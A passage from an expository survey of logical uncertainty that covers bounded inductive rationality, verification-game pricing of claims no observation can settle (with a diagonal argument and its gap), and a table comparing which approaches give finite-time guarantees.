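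Since no hypothesis can bid more than its remaining allowance, the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. After 10,000 rounds, this limits the average overestimation to about 0.0016. But even if the hundredth hypothesis is good, it needs about 10²¹⁷¹ rounds to save enough allowance to outbid others that keep bidding just under 0.5.

Except in trivial cases, the agent also needs more computing time than its hypotheses, just as a logical inductor needs more than its traders. The extra time required can grow as slowly as one likes. The theory does not specify how estimates for related claims should fit together, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could imply such coherence.

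### Betting on claims that nobody can settle

A bet that some number has a given property can pay out when someone finds the number, but no single observation can settle a claim such as "for every *n*, there is a pair of twin primes above *n*". Logical induction uses proofs to settle bets on such claims, so the prices depend on the chosen axioms. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) want prices that don't depend on a choice of axioms.

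Checking a claim over larger and larger finite ranges doesn't reliably show whether it is true. For example, the claim "there is a largest number" is true in every finite range of numbers but false for the numbers as a whole. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payout rule can converge to the right value for all claims with four or more alternating layers of "there is" and "for every".

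One approach replaces the payout rule with a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. Verifier defends the claim and Falsifier attacks it. When the claim begins with "for every", Falsifier names one or more numbers to test, and when it begins with "there is", Verifier names one or more candidates. Play continues until a program can check the remaining statement, and the winner receives 1. If the claim is that there are infinitely many twin primes, Falsifier might name 1,000, and Verifier could win by replying with the larger pair 1,019 and 1,021. The price of the claim is what traders will pay to play as Verifier.

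A claim is *constructively true* if some program can play Verifier and beat every program that plays Falsifier. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh state as a theorem that the price of every such claim tends to 1, and that the price tends to 0 if Falsifier has a winning program. If the twin prime conjecture is true, Verifier can win by searching for the next pair, and if it is false, Falsifier can win by naming a number above the last pair. The conjecture's price would therefore tend to the right value whether or not any particular axioms settle it. The theorem doesn't cover claims for which neither side has a winning program.

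But the theorem can't be true in general if a program computes the prices. Let *E* be a program that, on input *n*, checks each day after day *n* in turn and halts when it finds one on which the price of "*E* halts on every input" is below 0.5.

- If the claim is true, Verifier can win by running *E* and reporting how long it takes. The price should then tend to 1, so it is below 0.5 on only finitely many days, and *E* runs forever on large inputs.
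- If the claim is false, Falsifier can win by naming an input on which *E* runs forever. The price should then tend to 0, so *E* halts on every input.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. But the proof has a gap, because players may pass for as long as they like. The trader in the proof buys cheap tickets on a true claim and would win every game that finished, but an opponent who is bound to lose can stall forever and leave the trader's money tied up. The proof still works for a claim that some number has a property a program can check, because a ticket holder can name the number and collect without waiting for anyone else.

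### Which guarantees hold in time to be useful?

| Approach | Who has limited computing power? | Average case or every sequence? | Guarantee at a finite time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | The traders | Every computable order of theorems | No |
| Optimal estimators | The reasoner and its rivals | Average over a given distribution | Yes, against short programs, if one can generate questions with answers |
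| Heuristic estimators that match sampling | The reasoner | Average over random second inputs | Yes, where the principle holds |
| Bounded inductive rationality | The hypotheses, and the agent slightly less | Every sequence of choices and rewards | For overestimation, but not for good choices |
| Verification games | The traders | Every sequence, for a narrower class of claims than the theorem states | No |

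The useful finite-time guarantees for accuracy all involve averages. Kosoy's estimator can measure competing estimators on examples because the process that generates the questions is known, and an estimator that matches sampling has a known distribution of inputs. An adversary who chooses the questions one at a time can make either average irrelevant. Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality can handle such an adversary, but they need an unknown number of rounds to learn.

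Someone who has to bet tomorrow on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi may have neither a suitable distribution nor enough time to learn.
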